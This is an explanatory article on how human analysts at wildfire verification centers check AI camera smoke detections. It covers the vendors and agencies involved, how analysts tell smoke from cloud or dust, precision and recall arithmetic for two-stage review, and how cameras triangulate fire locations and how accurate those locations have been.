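# Human verification centers that confirm AI smoke detections before dispatch

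## What verification centers do and who runs them

Wildfire cameras stand on mountaintops, cell towers and fire lookouts across the western United States, and software scans their images for smoke. A person usually checks each detection and decides whether it is a fire before fire engines go out. The staffed desk where this happens is a verification center, and the person who checks is an analyst, whatever their job title. Analysts may work for the company that supplies the cameras, an electric utility or a fire agency.

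The Diamond Fire in Arizona followed the usual course. *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI* (Pineda and Peterson, 2026) reports that software detected possible smoke one March afternoon on a camera feed from the Coconino National Forest. Analysts checked that it was not cloud or dust, then notified the state's forest service and Arizona Public Service (APS), the state's largest electric utility, which had paid for the camera. Firefighters contained the fire before it passed 7 acres (2.8 hectares). This one small fire can't prove that the camera made the difference, since crews might have contained it anyway.

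### From the camera to the fire engine

Detection begins with a camera scan. Cameras in ALERTCalifornia, a network that the University of California San Diego runs with the state fire agency CAL FIRE, make a full rotation every two minutes, taking 12 photographs each time, according to Government Technology. Pano AI, a San Francisco company that sells cameras and monitoring as one service, advertises a 360-degree panorama every minute in *Early wildfire detection and intelligence for rapid response*.

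Software then separates smoke from everything else in the images by day and looks for heat at night, Pano's co-founder Arvind Satyam told Tracy (2026) for the PBS NewsHour. A flag is a detection of possible smoke that no person has yet reviewed. In California, the flag comes with a percentage of certainty and an estimated location, according to the Qualcomm Institute's *AI Fire-Detection Tool Honored with “Innovations in Networking” Award by CENIC*.

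The analyst then reviews the camera footage for a more ordinary explanation, most often fog, dust or cloud, as Scientific American reported of Pano's staff. In Connecticut Public's *AI is watching for wildfires across the drought-stricken West* (2026), Pano's chief executive, Sonia Kastner, recalled a more unusual case, a snow blower on a Colorado mountain. Review time is the time from the flag's appearance to the analyst's decision, including any wait in the queue.

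Crews need to know where a confirmed fire is. A single camera gives a bearing, the compass direction from the camera to the smoke, but only a rough idea of distance. With two or more cameras, analysts or software can triangulate the location by finding where the bearings cross. This step often overlaps with the review, because the software may include a first estimate of the location when it flags smoke.

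The analyst then sends an alert, which here means a notice issued to a fire agency or utility after a person has confirmed the flag. Pano's customers get a text message that reads "PANO ALERTS", according to the Arizona Daily Star. Vendors and agencies often use "alert" for unreviewed detections as well, so a published count of alerts may include many that nobody had checked.

Dispatch, the order that sends engines, aircraft or crews to a location, is a separate decision that the fire agency normally makes. Patrick Roberts, a researcher at the nonprofit RAND, pointed out to Pineda and Peterson that even after a correct detection, someone still has to decide whether to send help at once or keep watching, where to send it, and whether to consider evacuation.

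A real fire can fall out of this chain before anyone hears of it, and it matters where. A missed fire is one that was visible to a camera but that the software never flagged, or flagged too late to help. A wrongly dismissed fire is one that the software did flag and an analyst rejected. Analysts who only review flags have no chance of catching a missed fire, because nothing comes up on their screens. The remedy has to come from better software or from some other source, such as a 911 caller. A wrongly dismissed fire did come up, and a person turned it down, so the remedy lies in the review itself. (A fire behind a ridge, out of every camera's line of sight, is neither.)

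*EPIC 3.45 Automated Fire Detection from Wildfire Alert Cameras* (2024), the final report on a trial by the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), uses "false negative" to mean a case where smoke or fire exists and the AI does not detect it. The false-negative rate therefore does not count real fires that the AI detected but analysts rejected.

### Who runs the desk

Analysts at Pano AI's Intelligence Center review every detection before anyone outside the company hears of it, and Pano AI sends confirmed incidents to all of a customer's response partners at the same time. Its customers are utilities, government agencies and forestry businesses, which pay around $50,000 per camera per year for a service that includes this review. John Gale, who heads the company's US government affairs, told the Arizona Daily Star that Pano deliberately sets its software to flag things that "may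 or may not be smoke", so as not to miss anything. That setting makes sense only because analysts then do nearly all of the filtering. Michael Hale, who manages the state's dispatch center in Phoenix, said that it had received a few false positives since the agency began using the cameras in March 2026. Real smoke that analysts wrongly reject is harder for a customer to notice, because rejected flags do not become alerts.

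CAL FIRE sends the software's flags directly to its own staff. In 2023, it announced a trial in six of its regional units, in which the software would notify emergency command centers (ECCs), the dispatch centers that take emergency calls and send crews, of anything that needed a closer look. All 21 of CAL FIRE's ECCs now receive the flags in real time, and the duty officers and center staff who start the response get them next, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *AI Cameras Catch Fires Early*. Before the software arrived, people at the command centers watched the footage themselves, which was tiring and led to errors, the Los Angeles Times (2023) reported.

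In this arrangement, review and dispatch happen in the same place and can overlap. The Qualcomm Institute said that trained watchstanders vet and confirm an incident before firefighters respond. But Phillip SeLegue, CAL FIRE's staff chief of intelligence, told Tracy that the agency trusts the system enough that it is "already starting the process of sending resources" when a detection comes in. Both accounts may be true of different fires, since a thick column of smoke in dry brush at the height of summer needs less checking before dispatch than a faint smudge on a foggy morning.

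PG&E runs a utility watch desk, the Hazard Awareness and Warning Center (HAWC), where employees monitor emergencies around the clock. The center grew out of a wildfire operations center that the company opened in 2018, and it took on its wider role in 2021 or 2022 (PG&E has published both dates). PG&E's *Risk-Informed Wildfire Mitigation Strategies and Strategic Communications* (2026) lists the employees' fields as meteorology, fire science and system analytics. Besides cameras, they use dispatch tools, radio feeds, satellites, flight trackers and crowdsourced reports, according to the PG&E trial report.

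HAWC analysts and fire agencies look for different information. In 2021, when PG&E was first testing the software, a supervisor at the center told the Paso Robles Daily News that analysts pinpoint the smoke, work out whether it comes from a car, a dumpster or vegetation, and assess the threat to the public and to company facilities. If analysts confirm a fire, PG&E may warn its own crews, lower the pressure in a gas pipeline or cut power to a substation. Sending engines remains the fire agency's job. The software sends its detections to CAL FIRE's dispatch centers as well as to the HAWC, so both may be examining the same smoke at once for different purposes.

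Many places mix these arrangements. APS has its own command center in Phoenix that displays live camera feeds, but as a Pano customer, it also receives alerts that Pano's analysts have already confirmed.

Pano had deployed more than 1,400 cameras in 17 states by August 2026, according to Tracy. StateScoop's *California officials highlight AI, FireSat and predictive technologies* (2026) put ALERTCalifornia at 1,260 cameras, with 200 more due this year. Axios' *How AI helps spot wildfires before 911 calls* (2026) counted about 1,800 cameras, including more than 650 from PG&E, on ALERTWest, a platform that fire agencies, universities and utilities share. The last two totals probably overlap, because PG&E has described its cameras as part of ALERTCalifornia in one document and ALERTWest in another.

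### Why a person reviews the flags

Networks of this size have too many cameras for staff to watch by eye. PG&E said it tested the software partly because its analysts could not monitor more than 600 feeds by hand. The argument for having a person check the software's detections is mostly numerical.

A hypothetical network of 1,000 cameras, each producing one image every two minutes, would produce 720,000 images a day. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, analysts would face about 720 false flags a day, or one every two minutes.

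SeLegue said in an article by Axis Communications, which makes cameras for the California network, that the system alerted CAL FIRE to 3,600 fires in 2025, or about ten a day. If ten fires started within view of the imaginary network and the software flagged each one once, its recall, the share of real fires it identifies, would be 100%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, would be 10 out of 730, or about 1.4%. An agency that sent an engine to every flag would make 72 wasted trips for each real fire.

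The problem is the base rate, the share of examined images or flags that show real smoke, which here is ten images in 720,000. When smoke is that rare, even a small error rate on ordinary images produces far more false flags than there are fires. Better software helps, but less than one might expect. If the false-flag rate fell to a tenth of the assumed figure, there would still be 72 false flags alongside the ten fires.

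If analysts reject 99 of every 100 false flags and confirm all ten fires, human review cuts false alerts to about seven a day and raises precision to about 58%. If they also reject one of the real fires, precision slips only to about 56%, but the recall of the whole chain drops from 100% to 90%. A center that judged its performance only by how few false alarms it passed on would therefore hardly notice that it had dismissed a real fire.

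Falko Kuester, one of ALERTCalifornia's leaders, told Connecticut Public that the network's cameras record 10 million images a day. An error rate of 0.1% per image would mean 10,000 false flags daily. Either the real rate is much lower or the software merges many images into one flag before anyone sees it, and quite possibly both. A single fire also appears in many successive images, which raises the share of images that show fire without adding any new fires.

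In an early count covering nearly two months of use in 2023, the software alerted CAL FIRE to 128 incidents before anyone had called 911, and 77 of them proved to be fires, the Los Angeles Times reported. That is a precision of 60%, but it isn't directly comparable with the 1.4% in the example, because it is based on incidents rather than images and includes only those the software flagged before the public reported them. Recall can't be calculated from this count because it leaves out fires the software never flagged.

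In an early PG&E demonstration with just 46 cameras, large volumes of useless detections interfered with the analysts' work, according to the PG&E trial report. Some were false. Others were repeat notices of fires the analysts already knew about, and controlled burns, which crews light on purpose, were the largest source of these repeats. Detections of controlled burns are correct because the smoke is real, but someone still has to open each one and recognize the burn. PG&E limited its next trial to 160 of its more than 600 cameras, partly to keep the number of detections manageable.

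Kastner told Connecticut Public that a person reviews every alert before Pano sends it because crews don't need false alarms in the middle of fire season, when other fires are already burning. Neal Driscoll, who founded ALERTCalifornia, told Pineda and Peterson that human intervention keeps the risk of false positives low and also trains the technology to be more accurate.

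## How an analyst judges a flagged image

At CAL FIRE, a review can begin when the software emails the ECC responsible for the area, battalion chief David Acuna says in *Wildfire Prevention*, Martin's article for the chip company Nvidia.

A red box on the screen surrounds the part of the image the software flagged. Dean Veik, a former firefighter who works with ALERTCalifornia, told CBS News that the software looks for an anomaly, meaning a difference from the last image. Harmless things such as shadows, traffic and light also change in two minutes, so the box is more useful for showing the analyst where to look than for identifying what is there.

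The flag also carries a confidence percentage, which is easy to misread. Suppose a developer tunes a model on a collection in which about half the images show smoke, such as the Fire Ignition Library (FIgLib), a public set of camera images described in *FIgLib & SmokeyNet* (Dewangan, Pande and colleagues, 2021). A score of 90% might be right nine times in ten within that collection. On a mountaintop where only one image in 1,000 shows smoke, the same score would be right less than 1% of the time. Developers can correct for this with field data. Unless an analyst knows they have done so, the score is more useful for choosing which flag to open first than for judging whether it is a fire.

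The analyst usually zooms in next. In KESQ's *How firefighters are leveraging artificial intelligence technology to detect wildfires*, intelligence officer Teresa Babin-Lincoln does this at a center in Riverside, California, enlarging a red box that "needs a second set of eyes". Digital zoom only enlarges pixels that the camera has already recorded, while optical zoom uses the lens to capture new detail. But a camera that stops to zoom in on one smudge may miss smoke elsewhere on the horizon. In *Pano Rapid Detect*, Pano AI promises a new panorama every minute even while the 30x optical zoom is in use. Forest Watch, an older system, offered a second camera for the same reason, according to *Evaluation of three fire detection systems*, a 2010 report by Matthews, Sullivan and colleagues on an Australian trial.

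Earlier frames show whether a suspicious shape was there before and how it has moved. Martin reports that Pano's analysts use time-lapse for this. Some evidence that earlier frames help comes from tests on AI models rather than people. In *AI4Fire*, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) showed six general-purpose models 196 FIgLib images, first alone and then with an earlier, smoke-free image from the same camera. The models found between 51% and 64% of the smoke without the earlier image and between 55% and 74% with it, although four of the six also produced more false positives.

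That test was flawed because the time between the two images was enough to reveal the answer. When the researchers evened out the gaps and hid the clock, recall still rose by about six percentage points, but balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on smoky and clear images, rose by only about two. On these pairs, a simple program that measured how much the picture had changed was 54% accurate, little better than chance. The amount of change is therefore weak evidence of smoke, and an analyst has to judge what kind of change it is. A time-lapse shows much more than one earlier frame, so it may well help a person more.

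After dark, analysts depend more on near-infrared images, which record light just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. These may show smoke glowing above the flames, or only a bright spot that could be a fire, a headlight or a town. Matthews and colleagues reviewed reports from two camera systems in Victoria and found no obvious false alarms, but they found some of the reports unclear, particularly the night images.

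Satellite images provide a separate check. Pano runs a night model on images from a geostationary satellite, which stays above the same point on Earth and can monitor the same forest all night. A hot spot at the flagged location is strong evidence of a fire, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence against it, because a young fire may be too small for the satellite to detect or hidden by cloud.

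CAL FIRE's staff also consult other cameras and people on the ground, KESQ reports. A second camera helps locate the smoke, and it can show that a cloud that seems to rise from a ridge is actually miles behind it. If the second camera shows nothing, the analyst still has to check whether a hill is blocking its view.

### Known smoke and steam

Some plumes pass every visual test because they are real smoke or steam. A factory stack or a geothermal vent sends up a plume from the same point day after day, and zooming in only confirms that the plume is there. The analyst needs a map of known sources and a list of the burns that landowners and agencies have planned.

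FireWatch and Forest Watch, the two systems in the Australian trial that detected smoke automatically, let operators exclude places such as smokestacks by hand. This saves a good deal of work, but the system can then miss a wildfire that starts next to the stack. Planned burns can also escape, so an analyst can't ignore the area until the burn is over. Martin describes fire departments using Pano's cameras to check that no smoke rises outside the permitted zone.

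An analyst can only sometimes use permit records to tell whether smoke comes from a private burn. FireWatch's operators sent 217 reports from Victoria during the trial, and Matthews and colleagues could match 44 of them to private burns using permits or tower observations. Another 96 came outside the permit season, when landowners could burn without paperwork. A permit also didn't prove that anyone had lit a fire. The trial's rules required operators to report every fire they saw, and staff at the control center in Colac found the frequent alerts about harmless fires intrusive.

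### Telling smoke from cloud, fog and dust

Smoke has no firm outline. *Wildfire Smoke Detection System* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) explains that smoke's color, transparency and texture vary over a small area, whereas poor visibility and camera blur affect the picture more evenly. Clouds also have soft edges, and a single still image may not be enough to distinguish them from smoke.

Movement is often a better guide. Firefighters use "waterdogs" for pockets of fog that collect in the mountains after a wet thunderstorm and prompt mistaken 911 calls. A fire department quoted by KQEN News Radio (2019) advised people to wait a moment to see whether the supposed smoke dissipated. Gold Hill Town's *Water Dogs* advises residents to note whether a plume grows or shrinks, whether its color changes, and whether it keeps coming from one place or drifts free like a cloud. An analyst can make the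 same checks with a time-lapse.

An analyst can usually recognize dust because it follows whatever raised it. A plume that travels along a road and thins out when the vehicle stops is probably not a fire. Exhaust also moves with the vehicle, and The Express Tribune lists a truck with smoky exhaust among the things CAL FIRE's software has wrongly flagged.

Software like SmokeyNet leaves analysts with the clouds that are hardest to judge, the ones on the hills where smoke would also appear. Dewangan and colleagues cropped the top of each image, well above the horizon, to reduce false positives from clouds, but low clouds remained a regular source of error for their model.

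Smoke from a young fire may not behave like the smoke in a training picture. It can fade and return, so an analyst who dismissed everything that faded would miss some fires. In Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, a former fire lookout recalled a brownish wisp that puffed up from the trees, faded and puffed up again. It had disappeared by the time the lookout turned the sighting instrument toward it.

Viewing conditions also matter. *Factors Influencing the Discovery of Forest Fires by Lookout Observers* (1938) lists haze, the background behind the smoke, distance and the sun's position among the factors that affect how soon a lookout can detect a fire. The same factors affect cameras. KTVU's *Cal Fire tests AI program for fighting wildfires* puts the range of ALERTCalifornia's cameras at 60 miles (97 km) on a clear day, but pale smoke at that distance, against a pale sky, may appear only as a slight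 change of tone. If an analyst sees no smoke in such a poor view, that is only weak evidence that there is none.

### Confirm, dismiss or keep watching

An analyst confirms the flag after concluding that the smoke comes from an unplanned fire, and dismisses it after finding an ordinary explanation. At Pano, the alert that follows confirmation contains coordinates, live video, wind speed and temperature, according to Brodsky, in *The race to teach AI to fight fires*.

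Analysts often can't confirm or dismiss a flag right away, but they can keep watching. FireWatch's operators could send the camera back to the same spot every 20 to 30 seconds to build up a sequence, and could adjust the contrast to bring out faint smoke. The lookout in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine similarly logged the area in a notebook and checked it on the next round of the tower. Waiting improves the evidence, but a real fire keeps growing. Someone also has to remember to look again, which is harder when other flags are arriving.

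How long an analyst should wait before reporting smoke depends on whether the center considers a false alarm worse than a delayed response to a real fire. One fire lookout's supervisor taught that reporting a false smoke was better than letting a fire burn unchecked. A vendor whose customers complain about false alarms may prefer to wait longer.

The decision can also affect later flags. Suzann Leininger, a CAL FIRE intelligence specialist, told The Express Tribune that she reviews recorded video of detections and marks each one right or wrong, which helps train the software. If reviewers mark real smoke as a mistake, they risk teaching the model to ignore similar smoke.

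### How accurate people are

Dewangan and colleagues measured human accuracy directly in 2021. They chose one image at random from each of the 62 fires in their test set and showed it, with the frame before it, to three lab members experienced in classifying wildfire smoke. Each recorded whether smoke was present. SmokeyNet also worked from two frames, but its scores come from the full test set of about 4,900 images.

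| Measure | Three lab members, average | SmokeyNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.5% | 83.5% |
| Precision | 93.5% | 89.8% |
| Recall | 74.4% | 76.5% |

The three people missed slightly more smoke than SmokeyNet, but they were more often right when they reported it. The comparison is uneven because more of their images contained smoke. Their average scores imply about 43 of the 62 images, or roughly 70%, against about half of the full test set. A high share of smoky images raises precision because there are fewer clear images to mistake for smoke. With the same error rates on an even mixture, the three people would have scored about 81% for accuracy and 86% for precision, and they would no longer have led SmokeyNet in precision. This estimate rests on only about two false positives per person, so it is better not to declare a winner.

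The recall figure probably understates what a working analyst can do. The expert who labeled the images could watch each fire's whole sequence and mark the first moment smoke was visible, while the three participants saw two frames about a minute apart. Some of the smoke they missed may therefore have been traces that the expert recognized only by watching later frames. An analyst with zoom and a time-lapse has more information than the participants did, and can also check another camera or wait for the next frame. A red box also shows the analyst roughly where to look.

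Precision at a verification center could be higher or lower than in the test. The test drew its smoke-free images at random from the period before each fire, so many must have been easy to judge. The smoke-free images an analyst sees are mainly ones the software has already mistaken for smoke. The lab members also had no queue to work through and no night shift.

Newer comparisons with people are scarce, and they don't measure accuracy in judging flags. *Image-based Early Detection System for Wildfires* (Ranadive, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that a model from the company Alchera detected smoke 2 minutes 57 seconds sooner, on average, than a human operator. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested much newer models on judging flags, but compared them with the simple program that measures change rather than with people.

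The Australian trial compared an experienced observer in a fire tower with complete camera systems, including the people who reviewed their flags. While the tower was staffed, the observer reported 45 of 47 private burns, FireWatch reported five and Forest Watch reported two. Many of the burns were far beyond the cameras' design range of roughly 15 km, and cameras have improved since 2010. Still, the researchers suggested that seeing the landscape only through a camera may limit operators more than inexperience does, and this possibility still deserves a test.

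### What review removed in the 2021 Pano pilot

Pano tested its service with two utilities, PG&E and Portland General Electric, during the 2021 fire season. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which advised on the project, published the results in *360-Degree, AI-Based Imaging for Wildfire Situational and Locational Awareness* (2022). Pano's Intelligence Center screened out things such as industrial smoke, geyser plumes and dust clouds before they reached the utilities. The project team also asked for several new functions, and Pano added time-lapse and look-back tools.

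The utilities received more than 50 wildfire alerts, and over 90% were accurate. That is a good result, but the sample is small. If 45 of 50 alerts had been right, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under 80% to about 96%. The figure also covers only the alerts that Pano sent. EPRI reports how quickly the platform detected a group of test fires, but not how many real fires the reviewers rejected.

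EPRI also reports that the false positive rate fell from about 1.6% in late July to 0.37% in early October, but doesn't state the denominator. The rate can hardly be a share of the alerts, because 0.37% of about 50 alerts is less than one. If it were a share of the flags, more than 98% of them would have been real, leaving the reviewers almost nothing to screen out.

The percentages are more plausibly shares of images. Each Pano station produced a panorama every minute, or 1,440 a day, so 1.6% would mean about 23 false flags per station per day, and 0.37% about five. This reading is a guess, and the numbers would be higher if the software divided each panorama into several images. EPRI credits the improvement to the AI models, which seems reasonable, though July and October also differ in weather, dust and fog. The two rates don't indicate how much of the filtering people did.

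### What a second check does to recall

Review is the second of two filters, and a fire has to pass through both. If *r* is the share of visible fires that the software flags and *a* is the share of those flagged fires that analysts accept, then:

combined recall = *r* × *a*

Suppose 200 fires in a season are visible on camera. The software flags 180 of them, so *r*, the share of visible fires it flags, is 90%. It also produces 1,800 false flags. Analysts accept 95% of the flagged fires, or 171, and 2% of the false flags, or 36.

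| | Fires found | False positives | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 180 | 1,800 | 90% | 9.1% |
| After review | 171 | 36 | 85.5% | 82.6% |

Precision rises as long as analysts accept a larger share of the real flags than of the false ones. Recall can't rise, because *a* can't exceed 100%. The best that review can do for the flagged fires is to lose none of them. (An analyst might happen to notice a second fire while looking at the first, but no center can plan on that.)

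Better analyst review can raise recall as much as better software can. If the analysts in the example accepted 98% of the real fires instead of 95%, combined recall would rise to 88.2%. The developer would have to raise the software's recall from 90% to almost 93% to get the same gain.

The formula needs the rate at which analysts accept flagged smoke, and a test on randomly chosen images doesn't measure that. Multiplying the SmokeyNet recall figures, 76.5% and 74.4%, gives a combined recall of 57%, but this is right only if people and software make their mistakes independently. In practice both tend to miss faint smoke, so the smoke that the software flags is probably easier than average for a person to recognize. The combined recall would be 74.4% if their mistakes overlapped as much as possible, and about 51% if they overlapped as little as possible.

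### When a dismissed fire is flagged again

These calculations assume that analysts see each fire only once, but the software may flag a growing fire several times. Suppose it flags 1,000 fires and analysts confirm 60% of them at first sight, dismissing the other 400. Five minutes later the smoke is larger, the software flags those 400 again, and the analysts confirm 80%, or 320. After another five minutes they confirm 95% of the remaining 80, or 76, which leaves four fires unconfirmed.

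The share of flagged fires that analysts accept has risen from 60% to 99.6%. The early mistakes caused an average delay of about 2.4 minutes across the confirmed fires, and a ten-minute delay for 76 of them.

Some evidence suggests that software catches growing smoke on a later attempt. Ranadive and colleagues followed 869 smoke events over two months in 2022. Alchera's model detected 60.5% of them within a minute of the first smoke, 86.9% within five minutes and the rest later. They don't explain how they compiled the list, so it may leave out smoke that nobody noticed. *SmokeBench* (2025), a test of general-purpose AI models, is consistent with this. Larger volumes of smoke were substantially easier to detect, while contrast had comparatively little effect.

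A second flag helps only if it reaches the analyst. Dewangan and colleagues describe a 2019 field test in which another research team suppressed repeat detections for an hour so that one event would not produce a stream of notices. This is sensible for a fire that people already know about, but after a wrong dismissal it could hide the growing smoke for most of an hour. Excluding the location by hand could hide it for longer.

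An analyst may also dismiss a repeat flag for the same reason as the first. If 100 of the 1,000 hypothetical fires were beside a factory and analysts always mistook their smoke for the factory's, the acceptance rate could not exceed 90%, however many times those fires were flagged.

Something similar may have happened in the Australian trial. After it ended, FireWatch searched its records for 16 known burns that its operators had not reported. The software had correctly flagged smoke from ten of them, but operators had dismissed it. Matthews and colleagues considered some of the dismissals reasonable, because crews were burning many piles of logging debris close together and a separate report for each would have added little. But operators reported none of the ten burns before the trial ended, regardless of any later flags. The weather was mild and damp, and the researchers' own test fires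 spread slowly, so an analyst waiting for the smoke to become obvious could have waited a long time.

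## How the smoke is located from one or more cameras

To turn smoke in a picture into a bearing, software needs the camera's position, its heading (the compass direction at the center of the image) and its field of view (the angle the lens takes in from left to right). For an ordinary lens, smoke in pixel column *u* of an image *W* columns wide has this bearing, where *F* is the field of view:

bearing = heading + arctan[(2*u*/*W* − 1) × tan(*F*/2)]

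Suppose a camera faces due east, or 90°, with a 60° field of view and an image 3,000 pixels wide. Smoke in column 2,250, halfway from the center to the right edge, is on a bearing of about 106°. Dividing the 60° evenly across the picture would give 105° instead, and at 16 km (10 miles) that line would pass about 300 m from the smoke. (On a stitched panorama in which every column covers the same angle, the even division is correct.)

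The width of the software's detection box usually limits the precision of a bearing more than image resolution does. In this example, one column of pixels covers about 0.02°, or less than 6 m at 16 km. *Lessons learned from operating a public wildfire detection system* (Govil, 2021) describes a volunteer project in Southern California whose model checks each image in squares 299 pixels wide. On the example camera, one square would span about 6°, or 1.7 km at the same distance. The project's system narrows the bearing by scoring overlapping squares, then draws a thin wedge on a map, extending 40 miles (64 km) from the camera. An analyst who clicks on the smoke itself can usually get a narrower bearing than the box gives.

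The heading is harder to get right. A motorized mount reports its pan angle, but that angle is accurate only if the mount is aligned correctly, and a storm or a repair visit can change the alignment. The usual remedy is to compare the map bearing of a landmark in the image, such as a peak or radio mast, with the bearing the software calculates. If the map gives 112° and the software gives 112.5°, every bearing from that camera needs half a degree subtracted.

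Software can use the skyline as a landmark. *HorizonNet for visual terrain navigation* (2026) describes a method that calculates the horizon from a terrain model and fits it to the horizon in the image. An error in the camera's heading appears as a sideways shift between the two. An earlier method by Baboud and colleagues aligned 86% of 28 mountain photographs to within 0.2°, according to *Comparison of Semantic Segmentation Approaches for Horizon/Sky Line Detection* (2018). For smoke 16 km away, a 0.2° error moves the estimated position about 56 m sideways. The method did less well on the rest of the photographs, so someone should still check the fit before relying on it.

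The heading must also be recorded at the same time as the picture. In its *Required Capabilities for DFPC Wildland Fire Monitoring Cameras* (2021), the Colorado Division of Fire Prevention and Control asks vendors to publish each camera's position and last reported heading within 120 seconds, so that cameras from different companies can appear on one map. If a firefighter turns the camera during those two minutes, pairing a new picture with the old heading could make the bearing wrong by many degrees.

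### Where two bearings cross

Two cameras and the smoke form a triangle. Let *b* be the distance between the cameras, and let *P* and *Q* be the angles at the first and second cameras between the line to the other camera and the line to the smoke. The two lines of sight cross at an angle *A* = 180° − *P* − *Q*, and the smoke is *b* × sin *Q* / sin *A* from the first camera. If the cameras are 16 km apart and both angles are 60°, the smoke is 16 km from each.

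A bearing error moves the line sideways at the smoke by the distance multiplied by the error in radians. Half a degree is 0.0087 radians, so at 16 km the line is off by about 140 m. When one line moves, the crossing point slides along the other, and it slides further if the lines are nearly parallel. If the two cameras' errors are independent, the root-mean-square position error is:

position error = √(*d*₁²*s*₁² + *d*₂²*s*₂²) / sin *A*

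Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the distances from the cameras to the smoke, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the typical bearing errors in radians. For two cameras each 16 km from the smoke with half-degree errors, the typical location error is about 200 m when the lines cross at 90° and about 580 m when they cross at 20°. If the bearing errors follow a bell curve, roughly a third of the locations will be off by more than this.

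When bearings from the cameras cross at a narrow angle, most of the uncertainty runs toward and away from the cameras, so the likely area is a long, thin ellipse, which a single pin on a map doesn't show. Smoke Point, an app that crosses bearings from public fire cameras, shows the location with uncertainty bounds, according to its App Store description.

The formula shows why camera stations need to be closer together than their viewing range suggests. In the 2021 Pano pilot, EPRI recommended spacing stations about 10 miles (16 km) apart for triangulation, although they could detect smoke about 25 miles (40 km) away on clear days. The table applies the formula to two cameras 16 km apart, with half-degree errors and smoke equally far from both.

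| Distance from each camera | Crossing angle | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 km | 90° | 140 m |
| 16 km | 60° | 230 m |
| 24 km | 39° | 470 m |
| 40 km | 23° | 1,260 m |

Smoke at the edge of the viewing range is easy to report but hard to locate. Smoke on the straight line through both cameras is even harder to locate, because the bearings coincide and don't cross at a single point. Only a third camera off that line, or some other source, can determine its distance.

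Pano AI gives a more cautious detection radius of 15 miles (24 km). On a flat plain, a square grid of stations 10 miles apart would put an average of about seven stations within 15 miles of any point. With stations 20 miles apart, a quarter as many would still cover the whole plain, but many places would be within range of only one. Each camera costs around $50,000 per year, and much of the cost of the denser grid goes toward getting a second bearing on the smoke. In mountains, a ridge can block the view from several of those seven stations at once.

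Three or more bearings rarely meet at exactly one point. *DashCam Video* (2025), a study of roadside cameras, uses the geometric median for a similar problem. This is the point with the smallest total distance to all the candidate locations, and one bad bearing shifts it less than it would shift an average. If three bearing lines form a triangle several kilometers across, at least one camera is probably misaligned or pointing at different smoke.

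### When only one camera has a view

With one camera, the column of a pixel showing smoke gives the bearing, and its row gives the angle above or below horizontal. Software can follow this line of sight over a digital terrain model until it reaches the ground. If the camera is at height *h* above a flat valley and the line of sight is at an angle *v* below horizontal, the horizontal distance is *h* / tan *v*.

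The estimated distance is very sensitive to the camera's downward angle. A camera 600 m above the valley floor looks down at about 2.1° toward a fire 16 km away. An error of 0.1° upward would put the fire about 780 m too far away, while the same error in the bearing would move it only 28 m sideways. The distance error is smaller when the camera looks down more steeply or the fire is on a slope that faces the camera.

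ForestWatch uses this method at the edges of a camera network, where triangulation isn't available, according to an account held by REF, the UK's assessment of university research. The underlying research improved the system's distance mapping from rough categories of near, middle and far to a resolution of 10 m. A fire's estimated location can still be off by more than 10 m if the line of sight doesn't start from the right part of the plume.

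If a fire is behind a ridge, the lowest visible smoke is well above the flames. The line of sight to that smoke passes over the ridge and the fire, then reaches the ground beyond the fire. The same thing happens when the analyst or software picks a point too high on a plume whose base is visible. In both cases, the estimated location is too far from the camera.

Wind adds a sideways error. A plume that has drifted 500 m across the view at 16 km shifts the bearing by about 1.8°, more than three times the half-degree error in the example. Triangulation doesn't correct this, because two cameras aimed at the same drifting puff may give a precise location beneath it, where there is no fire.

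### How accurate the locations have been

The Australian trial provides some of the few published distances. Its third system, EYEfi, had no automatic detection at the time. A person aimed the camera at the smoke, and software traced the line of sight from the center of the image to the ground. Matthews and colleagues cite an earlier test in which EYEfi was accurate to 150 m with 95% confidence at a range of 15 km. This is a good result for one camera and suggests that the geometry can work well when the target is clear.

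Results in the field were much more uneven. FireWatch reported 13 fires managed by the state land agency in Victoria. It placed eight inside the burned area or within 1 km of it, and the other five between 3.7 and 10 km away. The method usually seems to work but sometimes picks the wrong hillside, a pattern that ordinary measurement error explains less well. Even the eight closer locations may be less accurate than they appear, because the researchers counted any location inside the perimeter as having no error. The largest burn covered 1,075 hectares, which would be 3.7 km across if it were round.

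The worst error came in New South Wales, where FireWatch placed a burn more than 18 km from its true position, which was 4.8 km from the tower. Matthews and colleagues attribute the trial's gross errors to the system reporting locations behind the burns. In Victoria, the largest errors involved burns visible from only one tower, and every fire that could be triangulated was accurately located.

The researchers expected triangulation errors to be smaller than the fire, which is reasonable for the large burns in the trial but not for the small fires a verification center most wants to catch. A 200 m error is smaller than the fire only when the fire is more than 200 m across, or about 3 hectares (8 acres).

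Tower observers also make location errors. The trial's observer was off by as much as 1.8 km, and gave one location only as a state forest near a named road, which was correct but covered about 8 by 4 km. Matthews, Sullivan and colleagues (2012), in *Field evaluation of two image-based wildland fire detection systems*, concluded that all the methods had similar location errors once they had detected a fire, and that operator skill was important for every system.

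A 2022 Canadian trial tested six newer systems on one lookout tower in Alberta. FPInnovations' *Rising to the challenge to detect wildfires early* lists IQ FireWatch, apparently a later version of the Australian trial's FireWatch, among them. IQ FireWatch had the best location accuracy and beat the human lookout, according to SA Forestry Online's *Local wildfire detection system shines*, an article about the rival system FireHawk. The article gives only the ranking, so IQ FireWatch's typical error could be 100 m or 2 km. Because all six systems shared a tower, the trial tested single-camera location.

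Error distances for today's American networks are harder to find. EPRI's project team made triangulation accuracy one of the Pano pilot's measures of success, but the published results describe triangulation only as accurate. Mori's *The first five minutes* (2026), an article for Microsoft, says the software in California compares camera angles and verifies the location before sending an alert. WSOC-TV's *AI technology helps firefighters detect wildfires before 911 calls* (2026) says the technology helps pinpoint a fire's "exact coordinates". Neither article gives an error in meters. The weather company AEM advertises "99% location accuracy" in its *Intelligent Camera Solutions for Wildfire Risk Management* (2024), but a percentage is of little use to a dispatcher without a distance, because it could mean being within 100 m of the fire 99% of the time or within 5 km.

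### What the analyst does by hand

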